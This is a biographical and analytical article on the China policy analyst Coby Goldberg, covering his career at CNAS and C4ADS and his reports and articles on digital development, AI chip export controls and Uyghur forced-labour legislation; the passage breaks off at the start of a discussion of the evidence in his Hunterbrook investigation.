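# Coby Goldberg: career and published work on China and technology policy

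## Education and career

Coby Goldberg is an American analyst of China who has written on American technology policy towards Asia, China's defence industry and Chinese investment abroad. In 2020 he was an intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. By March 2021 he had joined another Washington research organisation, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS). By February 2025 he had left C4ADS and was studying law at the University of Chicago.

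### Princeton, Beijing and the first internships

Goldberg earned a bachelor's degree in East Asian Studies at Princeton University, with a certificate (Princeton's equivalent of a minor) in the humanities. The fullest account of his time there is *Coby Goldberg*, his contributor biography in The Wire China, an online magazine about China's economy. He graduated summa cum laude, the highest Latin honour, and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society for the liberal arts. In his third year he spent a semester in the philosophy department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The biography does not give his graduation year, but CNAS called him a recent graduate in September 2020, so he probably graduated that year.

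Goldberg's senior thesis examined how contemporary Chinese science fiction treats history, technology and the individual. It won the Marjory Chadwick Buchanan Senior Thesis Prize for the best undergraduate research in the East Asian Studies department. His background before technology policy was in language, philosophy and literature, and none of his published biographies mentions training in engineering or economics.

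Before CNAS, he held several internships. One was at Kamsky Associates, a firm that advises on cross-border business with China. The others were at non-profit organisations in Asia, including an environmental group in southeast China and a migrants' rights group in Thailand, neither of which The Wire China names. A shorter note that CNAS published in September 2020 also mentions the group in Thailand and the advisory firm, which it places in New York but does not name. Neither account dates the internships. At the time, Goldberg was proficient in Chinese and had begun to learn Korean.

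### The post at CNAS

CNAS is a non-profit think tank on defence and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded it in 2007. It calls itself bipartisan and has a policy of taking no institutional positions, so its publications represent only their authors' views. Goldberg co-wrote all three CNAS reports that carry his name, so a recommendation in one of them should be cited as the joint view of its authors, not as the view of CNAS or of Goldberg alone.

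His post was named after Joseph S. Nye, Jr., the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "soft power". For its 2026 class, CNAS offered seven to ten places by open competition, each for six months of full-time work with a stipend of $1,900 a month. Research interns work within one programme; three programmes cover regions and four cover subjects, including technology. The terms may have been different in 2020, but a post of about six months would fit the known dates. Goldberg was an intern when a policy brief based on workshops in July 2020 came out that September, and he was working elsewhere by the following March. CNAS staff did not return to their office full time until September 2021, so he probably did much of the job from home.

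Sources describe Goldberg's post at CNAS as either an internship or a research position. *Designing a U.S. Digital Development Strategy* (Mohandas, Lee and colleagues, September 2020) lists him in its author notes as the Joseph S. Nye Intern with the Asia-Pacific Security Program. CNAS had renamed the programme the Indo-Pacific Security Program by March 2021, and the author notes in *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships* (Tankel, Curtis and colleagues, 2021) use the new name for his old post. CNAS's current profile, *Coby Goldberg*, lists him as a "Former Intern". The Wire China, however, described him as "a researcher with the Asia-Pacific Security Program", and C4ADS, his next employer, also calls him a former CNAS researcher in its staff profile, *Coby Goldberg*.

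These descriptions can all be true of the same months, since a research intern does research. CNAS is the best source for Goldberg's title because it conferred it, and it has used "intern" every time.

None of these biographies calls Goldberg a research associate, which is a separate staff title at CNAS. Joshua Fitt held that title in March 2021, and his entry comes just before Goldberg's in that month's author notes, so the two are easy to mix up. The biographies also don't place Goldberg in the Technology and National Security Program, although much of what he wrote at CNAS was about technology. Some of it concerned how the United States should respond to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building and selling digital infrastructure abroad. A regional programme could cover that subject as readily as a technical one.

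Goldberg did work with people from the technology programme. *The Future of the Digital Order*, a later CNAS report, has ten authors, including Goldberg, Martijn Rasser, Kara Frederick and Megan Lamberth. Rasser was the technology programme's director in 2021, according to the acknowledgements in *Party Capital* (Arterburn 2021), a C4ADS report. Frederick had also helped with the September 2020 brief, whose authors thanked her among their CNAS colleagues. Co-authorship is evidence only of a joint project, and the ten names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate who wrote what.

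### Collaborators

Most of Goldberg's main co-authors were senior to him. The table lists the posts they held when the work appeared, several of which differ from the titles on CNAS's website today. The CNAS authors' posts come from the notes in the two reports, and the list of joint work comes from CNAS.

| Co-author | Post at the time | Work with Goldberg |
|---|---|---|
| Siddharth Mohandas | Adjunct senior fellow, Asia-Pacific Security Program; director of research at The Asia Group | *Designing a U.S. Digital Development Strategy* |
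| Kristine Lee | Associate fellow, Asia-Pacific Security Program | The same brief; *Retooling Democratic Good Governance* |
| Joshua Fitt | Research assistant in September 2020, research associate by March 2021 | The same brief; *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships*; *The Future of the Digital Order* |
| Stephen Tankel | Associate professor at American University; adjunct senior fellow, Indo-Pacific Security Program | *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships* |
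| Lisa Curtis | Senior fellow and director, Indo-Pacific Security Program | *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships*; *The Future of the Digital Order* |
| Jordan Schneider | Host of the ChinaTalk podcast | *Congress Isn't Leading on Human Rights in China* |

Several of Goldberg's co-authors had worked in government. Mohandas had been principal deputy director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on long-term strategy. Tankel had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and in the Pentagon's policy office. Curtis was the National Security Council's senior director for South and Central Asia from 2017 to 2021, so she cannot have been running the CNAS programme when Goldberg was an intern there in 2020. Their joint report came out after she had joined CNAS and Goldberg had left.

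Lee and Fitt were closer to Goldberg in rank. Lee worked on US-China relations, American alliances in the region and the North Korean nuclear threat, and Fitt worked on Japan and the Korean peninsula. Goldberg's Chinese and his semester at Tsinghua clearly suited him to the team, though neither report lists who drafted which part.

### C4ADS

Goldberg moved to C4ADS between September 2020 and March 2021. *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships*, the second of the two CNAS reports, lists him in its author notes as an analyst with C4ADS's Counterproliferation Program. CNAS's web page gives the report's publication date as March 31, 2021. C4ADS hired several people remotely during 2020, but it is unclear whether he was one of them or started in early 2021.

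C4ADS is a non-profit that investigates security threats using public data. Its *About Us* page argues that money launderers, war profiteers and wildlife traffickers depend on the same banks, transport and communications as everybody else, and leave records each time they use them. Analysts gather these records, from company registries to satellite images, and link them to reveal networks. They then pass the results to partners who can act on them. C4ADS's *Annual Report 2020-2021* (2022) lists 36 analysts and an in-house database of more than a billion records and documents.

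The Counterproliferation Program examined the networks through which states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea obtain technology for nuclear and missile programmes, often in breach of sanctions or export controls (government rules that bar the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or allow it only under licence). Its work focused on particular companies, shipments and owners, whereas in the CNAS reports Goldberg and his co-authors had recommended what the US government should do.

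One of the main American instruments is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. For the period of that annual report, C4ADS credited the programme with supporting 16 additions to the list. It also linked ten additions to a US export control list to one of its studies, *Signals in the Noise*, which used machine learning to identify possible nuclear-related trade. These are C4ADS's own counts, and "supporting" an addition could mean anything from supplying the decisive document to confirming what officials already knew. The counts cover work done before or soon after Goldberg arrived, so they reflect the organisation's record rather than his own.

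China was a growing part of the programme. In 2020 C4ADS began a project to collect Chinese public records in bulk, and in its trial phase gathered more than ten million investment, corporate, trade and court records connected with China's defence industry. The project aimed to map each company's ties, which is close to the work Goldberg later did.

*Party Capital* came out of the same unit in 2021. Its author, Jason Arterburn, directed what the report calls the Counterproliferation Cell. He wanted a way to judge how close a Chinese company is to the party-state and what risk that creates for a foreign partner. Sorting companies into state-owned and private is of limited help, partly because the large groups have become so big and tangled. Arterburn cited research in which the average size of China's 100 largest conglomerates rose from 500 companies in 1995 to more than 15,000 in 2015. China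 Poly Group, for example, has one subsidiary, Poly Technologies, on the Entity List for weapons proliferation and another that has one of the world's largest art auction houses.

Arterburn's approach started with the data. The team collected public disclosures from more than 70,000 Chinese companies, universities and civil society organisations. It then added indicators of risk to the basic records, such as a state shareholding, political connections among a firm's people, or business in a sensitive industry. Networks that scored badly became candidates for closer investigation.

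Arterburn thanked Goldberg and six other C4ADS analysts and consultants by name for supporting "one or more aspects" of the report, which is not enough to attribute any particular finding to him. The same acknowledgements list Rasser as one of the outside experts who commented on drafts, so Goldberg kept some connection with the CNAS technology staff after he changed jobs.

He was later promoted to senior analyst. His C4ADS staff profile, which does not date the promotion, places him in the State-Sponsored Threats Program, working on China's defence-industrial complex, outbound investment and other parts of its economy. It lists two pieces of his analysis, *Open Gates* and *Zoned Out*. The change of programme may have been a reorganisation rather than a move, since C4ADS now lists State-Sponsored Threats as one of its main initiatives and counterproliferation as a topic.

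### Since C4ADS

That profile still listed Goldberg as a senior analyst in June 2026, but it was more than a year out of date. In early February 2025, he and the journalist Julia Case-Levine published an investigation, Hunterbrook Media's *As PDD Hit by Tariffs, Companies Enabling Chinese Surveillance Remain Nasdaq Listed*. The article can be dated by its coverage of the US Postal Service's brief suspension of parcels from China, which includes an update on their resumption on February 5. Its author note describes him as a law student at the University of Chicago and a former senior analyst at C4ADS, where he had worked on China's global business interests. Hunterbrook Media's page on him, *Coby Goldberg*, had the same description in December 2025. The dates he left C4ADS and entered law school are undocumented, and no later position has come to light.

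Hunterbrook Media publishes investigative journalism without advertising or a paywall, and may share articles with an affiliated investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, which can trade on them. When this article appeared, Hunterbrook Capital had a short position in PDD, the parent company of the shopping site Temu, so it stood to gain if PDD's shares fell. Hunterbrook Media disclosed this at the top of the page. The disclosure covered only PDD, not the three smaller companies (Taoping, Datasea and Luokung) whose links to Chinese police surveillance take up most of the article. The evidence on those three came from public contracts, government tenders, company announcements and Chinese-language articles, much as it would have at C4ADS.

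## The CNAS reports on competing with China

Goldberg's three CNAS reports came out in September 2020, March 2021 and November 2021. All concern how the United States can compete with China for influence in other countries. The first is about digital aid, the second about recovery from COVID-19, and the third about technologies and rules that help governments control their citizens. Goldberg was an intern when the first came out and had left CNAS before the other two.

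### *Designing a U.S. Digital Development Strategy*

Digital development means aid and investment that help poorer countries build networks, online services and technical skills. In 2020 many of these countries were choosing suppliers for 5G mobile networks and cloud computing, and Chinese companies were sometimes cheaper and faster than American ones. In a short policy brief, Mohandas and colleagues asked what the US government could offer instead. The brief came out of two days of online workshops that CNAS held in July 2020 with American experts, officials and company representatives. The Gates Policy Initiative, an advocacy group that Bill and Melinda Gates set up, funded it.

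The brief has four principles. First, government agencies should follow one strategy, with a single office or official coordinating them. These agencies include the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, and the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which finances private projects abroad. Second, private companies should play a large role, because the government would not match Chinese spending and, in the authors' view, should not try. Third, officials should start with "global swing states", countries such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam that had not committed to either an open or a closed internet. Fourth, the strategy should have a positive message about growth, jobs and skills, rather than set American companies against Chinese ones.

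That call for a positive message is in tension with Washington's original reason for interest in digital aid, since worries about China bring it money and attention. Mohandas and colleagues warned that presenting the aid as a way of countering China could be counterproductive, because the countries receiving it may decide that their own needs come second. A government that wants cheap broadband has little reason to pay more just because Washington distrusts the Chinese supplier. Mohandas and colleagues therefore wanted American offers to be attractive in themselves, for example by including long-term training, or cloud services with open standards that would help small businesses grow.

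They then put forward five "big ideas":

- Work with allies. The United States would run joint projects with Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and align USAID's digital strategy with the work of the British, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies.
- Support internet freedom. This included a Digital Rights Fund for local watchdog groups, money for tools such as virtual private networks, and a central government body to track Chinese digital projects abroad.
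- Take the lead on technical standards. Washington would agree on safe practices with allies and take them to international standards bodies. It would also train small companies to argue against laws that force firms to store data inside a country.
- Train people. American universities would work with universities in Southeast Asia, and the secretaries of state and commerce would lead delegations of technology executives to countries that American companies had neglected.
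- Recruit specialists. The State Department or USAID would offer fellowships, and a "Digital Peace Corps" would send volunteers from the American technology industry to work abroad for two years.

Some of these ideas seem to conflict with the warning. The proposed tracking body would evaluate every new Chinese digital project and have an agency design a response to each threat it found. Foreign governments would probably see that as a programme to counter China, whatever Washington called it. The warning also has little support. It concerns how people in developing countries would react, but the brief mentions no workshop participants from those countries and cites no survey of opinion there.

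The brief also gave roles to two bodies that no longer existed. Britain had merged its Department for International Development into the Foreign Office eight days before publication, and the State Department had merged its Bureau of International Information Programs into a larger bureau in 2019.

### *Positive Visions, Powerful Partnerships*

The second report is about how the pandemic changed competition in the Indo-Pacific. Tankel and colleagues thought the United States had already been losing ground to China and that COVID-19 could speed up the decline or help reverse it. They saw the best opportunity in the Quad, a forum of the United States, Japan, Australia and India, whose members had begun to cooperate more closely in response to China's behaviour after the outbreak. They thought competition was fiercest in Southeast Asia and that the Quad would be tested there. By helping the region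 recover, it could offer something better than criticism of Beijing.

Their first proposal was to follow through quickly on a plan for Japan, Australia and the United States to pay for at least a billion vaccine doses made in India. On the economy, they recommended help with debt, faster delivery of existing aid for infrastructure and training, small trade deals, and a study of whether to join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. On defence, they wanted closer integration with Japan and Australia, a broader relationship with India, and military exercises that could continue through another disruption.

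The vaccine plan stalled after India banned vaccine exports in April 2021, within weeks of the report, according to Reuters' *U.S. says delivering on vaccine pledge to Asia key to Quad credibility* (2021). Tankel and colleagues had suggested spreading production across several countries in the region, which would have reduced dependence on India, but only as one of several further options.

Tankel and colleagues consulted officials and experts in the United States and elsewhere, and three outside reviewers read full drafts. They disclosed that the Government of Japan paid for the report. Japan had an obvious stake in the report's recommendations, but there is no evidence that it influenced them. Jannis Jost's three-page review of the report appeared in the German journal SIRIUS in August 2021.

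### *The Future of the Digital Order*

*The Future of the Digital Order* (Cirillo, Curtis and colleagues, 2021) is the last, longest and broadest of the reports. It examines how authoritarian governments in China, Russia and the Middle East were using digital technology, and how the United States should respond. It draws mainly on news reports, think-tank studies and official documents. The Quadrivium Foundation, founded by James and Kathryn Murdoch, supported the work as part of a larger CNAS project on technology and illiberal government.

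The authors divided the subject into three "pillars". Information control covers censorship, propaganda, national databases and internet shutdowns. Surveillance covers cameras, facial recognition and other monitoring. Democracies use these too, as the authors acknowledged, but illiberal governments often go further and watch whole populations. Technology governance covers the laws, norms and technical standards that determine how people may use a technology, including rules on where companies store data.

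The China chapter begins with the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and then describes how Beijing's censorship reaches abroad. In 2020, for instance, the American company Zoom admitted closing accounts outside China at the Chinese government's request because their owners were planning to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre. The section on surveillance gives an estimate of 415 million cameras in China. Private companies supply much of the technology, and they use the profits and data from government contracts to improve it. The chapter also covers the ordinary benefits the same technology can bring. For example, the Chinese company with the most AI patents was the state electricity monopoly, which used AI to manage its grid.

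On governance, the authors described how Chinese companies' products can become the basis for other countries' laws. Companies such as ZTE and Dahua propose facial recognition standards modelled on their own products at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Countries without the staff to write their own rules often adopt the agency's standards directly, which gives those companies a market advantage. China also advises governments directly. With its technical help, Tanzania passed a cybercrime law and a licensing system that charged bloggers $900 for a three-year licence.

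Low prices are a large part of the Digital Silk Road's appeal. In Pakistan, Huawei laid an 820-kilometre fibre-optic cable in two years for $44 million, about the cost of four kilometres of railway. According to the chapter, 230 cities in 90 countries had contracted with Huawei by 2018 for "Safe City" projects, which combine cameras and other systems for policing and managing a city.

Cirillo and colleagues took that figure from a 2019 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and other counts are very different. Greitens (2020), in a Brookings Institution paper that they cited elsewhere in the chapter, quoted Huawei's claim to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, found only 73 agreements in 52 countries. One agreement may cover several cities, and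 a company has reasons to count generously, so all three numbers could be defensible. None of them measures how well the systems work. Cirillo and colleagues quoted a Thai expert who joked that the "smart city" in Phuket had turned out to be free Wi-Fi.

The other regional chapters suggest that China is only part of the problem. Russia relies more on vague laws, fear of prosecution and a national system for intercepting communications. Its methods are cruder than China's, but the authors thought they might be easier to copy, because many autocracies, like Russia, did not build censorship into their internet from the start. Governments in the Middle East had little interest in remaking the international order but were willing to buy Chinese systems.

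Demand of this kind limits what American policy can achieve. Many governments want surveillance technology for their own purposes and don't need Beijing to push it on them, so a good American alternative may not be enough to stop its spread. The authors thought that American equipment might usefully replace Chinese equipment in a democracy such as Israel, but that Saudi Arabia would use either for the same authoritarian ends. This is the best argument in the report, and it weakens the 2020 brief's case for offering alternatives to Chinese technology.

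The recommendations therefore vary with the type of country. Congress should pass a national privacy law. The United States should work with other democracies to set up a forum of 14 technologically advanced countries and to offer developing countries finance for alternatives to Chinese networks. With partners that are not democracies, it should bar American companies from joint ventures with Chinese firms in sensitive areas such as smart cities. It should use sanctions and export controls against China, Russia and Iran.

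### The recommendation on AI chips

The final recommendation is that the Commerce Department weigh two ways of restricting China's access to AI chips. It is based on China's dependence on American companies. Developers train AI systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can do many calculations at once. In 2021 three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, shared the world market. None of China's ten leading chipmakers specialised in GPUs, and the Chinese start-ups entering the field could not yet compete. Washington could therefore seriously damage Chinese AI companies by cutting off their supply.

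A broad export control risks encouraging import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones. The report mentions this risk without explaining it, but the usual reasoning is that few Chinese companies will choose a worse chip from a local start-up while they can buy Nvidia's. If nobody in China can buy from Nvidia, the start-up has a protected market, and its sales pay for better designs. The United States would hold China back for a time, but might eventually lose its Chinese customers and its leverage over them.

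The other option is end-use and end-user controls. End-use controls restrict sales based on what the buyer will do with a product, while end-user controls, such as the Entity List, restrict them based on who the buyer is. Such controls could block the sale of a chip for a military computer or a police surveillance system but allow the sale of the same chip to a games company. Most Chinese customers would keep buying American chips, so local rivals would have less opportunity to win their business. But these controls are hard to enforce, because an exporter has to know who the real customer is, and a permitted buyer can resell the chips or rent out computing power.

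The second option also includes targeted controls on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese company that can design a good GPU still needs a factory with specialised machines to make it. Cirillo and colleagues wrote that Chinese chipmakers were "entirely dependent on foreign sources" for these machines. That was too strong, because Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC already sold some types of equipment, but the most advanced machines did come from abroad. Restricting them would make it harder for China to replace the chips it could no longer buy.

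The report does not firmly support either policy. It contains no estimate of how quickly China could develop substitutes, what each option would cost American companies, or how often buyers would evade a targeted rule. It is also inconsistent. The recommendation is to compare costs and benefits, but the explanation below it calls for Washington to "cut off" China's means of importing AI chips, which sounds much more like a broad ban.

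### Who wrote what

Goldberg is not known to have been credited with any chapter of *The Future of the Digital Order*, but its list of ten authors suggests what he worked on. Each of the three regional programmes contributed its director and a former Nye intern: Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Jeff Cirillo for Russia and Europe, Ilan Goldenberg and Dania Torres for the Middle East, and Lisa Curtis and Goldberg for the Indo-Pacific. Joshua Fitt also came from the Indo-Pacific programme, and the other three authors had worked in the technology programme. Goldberg therefore most likely worked on China, though he may not have written the China chapter.

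The report also drew on other people's work. Its authors thanked Kristine Lee, Goldberg's co-author on the 2020 brief, for "invaluable contributions". The box containing the Huawei figure reuses analysis and wording from 2019 congressional testimony by Daniel Kliman, then head of the Asia-Pacific programme. Two of the domestic recommendations, on regular talks with technology companies and research into privacy-preserving technology, adapt earlier work by Kara Frederick.

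Some of the 2021 report's text clearly comes from the 2020 brief. The proposals for a Digital Rights Fund and for developing shared norms with allies appear in both in nearly the same words. Both also give the defunct Bureau of International Information Programs the job of supporting exchanges about digital norms. Only Goldberg and Fitt signed both reports, so this shared text is the clearest trace of Goldberg's earlier work in the later one, though he wrote the 2020 brief with three co-authors.

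The notes to the chip recommendation cite a conversation on August 3, 2020 between an unnamed "co-author" and Andrew Imbrie, then a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also cite a paper on AI chips by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the same center. The co-author is unlikely to have been Curtis, who was still in government at the time. Goldberg was at CNAS that summer, but so were Fitt, Frederick, Kendall-Taylor and Megan Lamberth, so the date does little to show which of them it was.

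### Later policy

In October 2022 the Commerce Department combined the two approaches. It required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and said it would normally refuse them. It also imposed end-use controls on products for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and tightened restrictions on chipmaking equipment. No known evidence connects these rules to the CNAS report. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since the report credits the idea to earlier work at Georgetown.

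Policy became less steady in 2025. In April the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case, with conditions on who could buy the chips and how they could be used. That brought policy on these chips closer to the targeted option.

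These changes don't clearly show whether the argument about import substitution is right. China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before October 2022, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington agreed to allow sales again. The controls probably strengthened a policy that Beijing would have pursued anyway, but it is hard to say by how much.

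In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, one of the main institutions in the proposals on digital aid, and the State Department took over its remaining work that July. Cirillo and colleagues had wanted USAID to set up a Digital Development Fund with the DFC, an idea Kliman had proposed in 2019, and to help write standards for digital projects. The DFC still exists and could finance networks, but USAID's staff and missions abroad would have done much of the work of finding projects and helping governments run them.

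CNAS (2025) returned to the Digital Silk Road with a different method in a report published about a decade after the programme began. Its technology team combined desk research with interviews in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The team found that the programme had become increasingly central to China's effort to displace the American-led digital order. The team was also still looking for a better alternative to offer, as Mohandas and colleagues had been five years earlier.

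## Articles for the press

Goldberg's two main pieces of journalism are a December 2020 article in Foreign Policy about Congress and human rights in China, written with Jordan Schneider, and a February 2025 investigation of Chinese surveillance companies for Hunterbrook Media, written with Julia Case-Levine. CNAS's list of his publications also has two items from the winter of 2020–21 that look like articles, a CNAS policy brief and a Financial Times report that he did not write.

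### Congress and human rights in China

Foreign Policy published *Congress Isn't Leading on Human Rights in China* on December 4, 2020, a month after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Schneider republished it in his newsletter, ChinaTalk, as *Biden Will Need to Lead Congress on Xinjiang and Hong Kong*. The openings match almost word for word, and a note at the end of the newsletter version credits Foreign Policy and Goldberg. The newsletter version refers to a customs decision of December 2 as "last week", so it probably appeared a few days after the original.

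Schneider and Goldberg argued that members of Congress talked tough about China but avoided their strongest options, and would continue to do so unless the president pushed them. They based this on conversations with more than 20 Republican and Democratic staffers. The only one they quoted by name was Mike Lucier, who worked for Jennifer Wexton, the House Democrat behind one of the bills they discussed. Staffers are well placed to know whether a bill will get a vote, but those working on a stalled bill have a reason to want the White House's help.

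Two of the bills concerned Xinjiang, the region in northwest China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities and put many to work. American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. But to stop a shipment, customs officers needed information linking particular goods or producers to forced labour, which was hard to get because nobody could investigate freely in Xinjiang.

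The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act would reverse the burden of proof. Customs would presume that anything from Xinjiang was the product of forced labour and keep it out unless there was "clear and convincing" evidence that it was not, a standard well above "more likely than not". In practice, an importer would have to trace its supply chain, and would lose the shipment if it couldn't find out, for example, who had picked the cotton.

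The Uyghur Forced Labor Disclosure Act would instead have worked through investors, by making companies listed on American stock exchanges audit their supply chains in Xinjiang and report what they found. Both bills had passed the House in September 2020, the Prevention Act almost unanimously and the Disclosure Act with 163 votes against. Schneider and Goldberg expected both to stall in the Senate, where lobbyists for companies such as Nike and Apple were trying to weaken or remove important provisions.

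The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, objected that the bills would hurt the Uyghurs they were meant to help, who would lose legitimate work if companies avoided Xinjiang altogether. It cited an American law on minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had led many buyers to avoid the whole region, including honest miners.

Schneider and Goldberg replied that United Nations experts had found that the American measures in Congo had "a massive and welcome impact". They also thought Congo was a poor comparison, because only some warlords there used forced labour, whereas in Xinjiang it was official policy. Lucier replied more bluntly that the bill was meant to make companies reconsider their suppliers in Xinjiang.

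The second reply is by far the best, because if the state runs the system, a buyer can't reliably separate free labour from forced labour. The point about Congo is weaker, since some research supports the Chamber. In 2016, for example, the economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea linked the minerals law to higher infant mortality near the affected mines. Schneider and Goldberg also suggested that the Chamber was really worried about costs and reputations, which may be true but doesn't answer its argument.

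On Hong Kong, Schneider and Goldberg wrote that Congress had been willing to punish officials but not to help residents. After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, Congress passed the Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which authorised sanctions. (The article also credits the act with ending Hong Kong's special trade status, but President Trump did that by executive order on the day he signed the act.) Two bills that would have let people leave had not reached a vote. The Hong Kong Safe Harbor Act would have admitted refugees who feared political persecution. The Hong Kong People's Freedom and Choice Act would have created up to 250,000 visas over five years for skilled workers, partly to make Beijing worry about losing them. House leaders had ignored attempts to attach it to the annual defence bill. Schneider and Goldberg didn't explain why, and the business lobbying they blamed for the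 Xinjiang delays hardly applies here.

They concluded that Biden would have to push Congress, though they thought "a slight push" might be enough. This would reverse the usual roles, because presidents had generally protected trade with China from Congress's concerns about human rights after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Biden could also act alone, for example by tightening import checks or speeding up visas for Hong Kongers, but a law would last longer than an order.

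### What happened to the bills

The forecast about Xinjiang was right in the short term. The Senate did not vote on either bill, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021. The Prevention Act then became law within a year, mostly through Congress's efforts. The Senate approved a new version without opposition in July 2021. By December its Democratic sponsor, Jeff Merkley, was saying that it was "time to get it over the finish line", as quoted in *Why Won't Democrats Collectively Stand Up To China's Genocide* (2021), a conservative opinion piece in The Federalist. The House passed its own version 428 to 1 that month, and the two chambers agreed on a common text within days. Biden signed it on December 23, 2021, and the ban took effect the following June.

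The White House did little publicly to push for the bill. Josh Rogin reported in The Washington Post that Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, had told Merkley in October that the administration preferred a more targeted approach and wanted allies' support first. The White House denied lobbying against the bill, but it publicly welcomed the final text only after Congress had agreed on it. Schneider and Goldberg therefore seem to have been wrong about who would have to lead on their most important example.

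They were more accurate about the Disclosure Act, which never became law. The House's version of the Prevention Act also included reporting requirements for listed companies, but negotiators dropped them from the final text. The business opposition the article describes may have had more effect on disclosure rules than on the import ban.

The first Hong Kong vote came sooner than they expected, when the House passed a version of the Freedom and Choice Act on December 7, 2020, three days after the article appeared. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it in the Senate on December 18, arguing that Democrats were using it to loosen immigration rules and that China could use it to send spies. Later attempts also failed, and the Safe Harbor Act never passed. In August 2021 Biden used his own powers to let Hong Kongers already in the United States stay and work for 18 months, and he later extended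 the protection twice. This fits the article's advice to use executive action where Congress would not act, but it offered much less than the bills because it did nothing for people still in Hong Kong.

Congress had already passed one law on Xinjiang before the article came out. The Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of June 2020 imposed sanctions on people responsible for abuses there, and Congress added a law on Tibet that December, according to a brief from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR (2021)). Schneider and Goldberg left out the June law, though they were writing about Congress's strongest measures and could fairly have called it a weaker one. Congress found it easier to punish Chinese officials than to accept costs for American companies or more immigration. The article contains much of the evidence for that explanation, but Schneider and Goldberg put more weight on the lack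 of presidential leadership.

Three years later, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, Chivvis and Miller (2023) found that Congress had passed various measures on China, often in close cooperation with the executive branch. They were more worried that Congress would go too far and cause a damaging escalation.

### Technology and government in Southeast Asia

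CNAS published Goldberg and Kristine Lee's policy brief *Retooling Democratic Good Governance* on December 1, 2020, three days before the Foreign Policy article. The brief is a fourth CNAS paper, in addition to the three reports on competing with China. The Open Society Foundations and the Quadrivium Foundation funded it.

Goldberg and Lee described how governments in Southeast Asia were using technology to watch and control their people. Chinese companies supplied much of the equipment. Malaysian police worked with the start-up Yitu to put facial recognition in body cameras, and the Philippines hired Chinese companies to install more than 10,000 cameras in seven cities. Goldberg and Lee also blamed American companies, above all Facebook, which had 99.4 percent of the social media market in Myanmar. Myanmar's army used fake accounts to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority.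 By the time Facebook acted, the accounts had more than a million followers and 700,000 Rohingya had fled the country.

They therefore wanted Washington to stop contrasting perfect American systems with Chinese ones and to support tools that worked. Their best example is Kawal Pemilu ("guard the election"), a project from Indonesia, where official results take about two weeks to arrive from some 810,000 polling stations. In 2014, after both presidential candidates claimed victory on election night, an Indonesian engineer organised volunteers to digitise each polling station's count so that anyone could check the official totals. The project worked because Indonesian law made the raw counts public, and a government could have prevented it by keeping them secret.

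Two of the other examples are less convincing. Goldberg and Lee attributed the Malaysian opposition's victory in 2018 largely to the spread of smartphones, which brought independent news to rural voters. But the opposition also had a popular former prime minister as its leader and a huge corruption scandal to campaign on. Goldberg and Lee also praised Singapore's COVID-19 contact-tracing app for protecting civil liberties, because it was voluntary, limited how officials could use the data and deleted the data after a set time. Five weeks later, Singapore's government admitted that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes.

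For American policy, they proposed that Facebook's regional offices meet regularly before elections with local civil society groups, which would know more about local disinformation. They also repeated the September brief's call for a Digital Rights Fund, and proposed that American defence and intelligence research agencies and In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that the CIA helped set up, pay for early work on technology that protects privacy. The money would help, but the activists and governments that Goldberg and Lee hoped to reach might be reluctant to use privacy tools with such backing.

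The Financial Times covered some of the same issues a month later. Reed and Murphy (2021), in *Facebook's push into Asia-Pacific runs into political hurdles*, reported that the company was expanding in developing Asian markets as growth slowed in the West, and was running into political disputes there. CNAS's list wrongly labels the article "By Coby Goldberg", but CNAS's page for it names John Reed and Hannah Murphy as the journalists and files it under news coverage. They may have quoted or consulted Goldberg, given his recent work on Facebook in the region.

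### The Hunterbrook investigation

Goldberg and Case-Levine's article for Hunterbrook Media also discusses the Prevention Act and how importers could avoid it. The article cites a 2023 congressional investigation into Temu and its rival Shein, which sent goods straight to American customers in small parcels. Parcels worth less than $800 were then exempt from duty and needed less paperwork, so customs was less likely to check them for forced labour. The investigators estimated that the two companies sent more than 30 percent of all such parcels. Temu acknowledged that it did not expressly ban the sale of goods from Xinjiang. The Trump administration ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025.

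Hunterbrook published the article on February 5, 2025, and called it a "months-long investigation" in its newsletter *Fake Facebook profiles, charging stall economics, and Chinese surveillance*. Most of the article is about the three surveillance companies listed on Nasdaq, which did not respond to questions. Case-Levine and Goldberg also interviewed Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who spent more than a year in prison after opening Uyghur-language schools and found that police had been monitoring his phone and email.

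The evidence differs a good deal between them:

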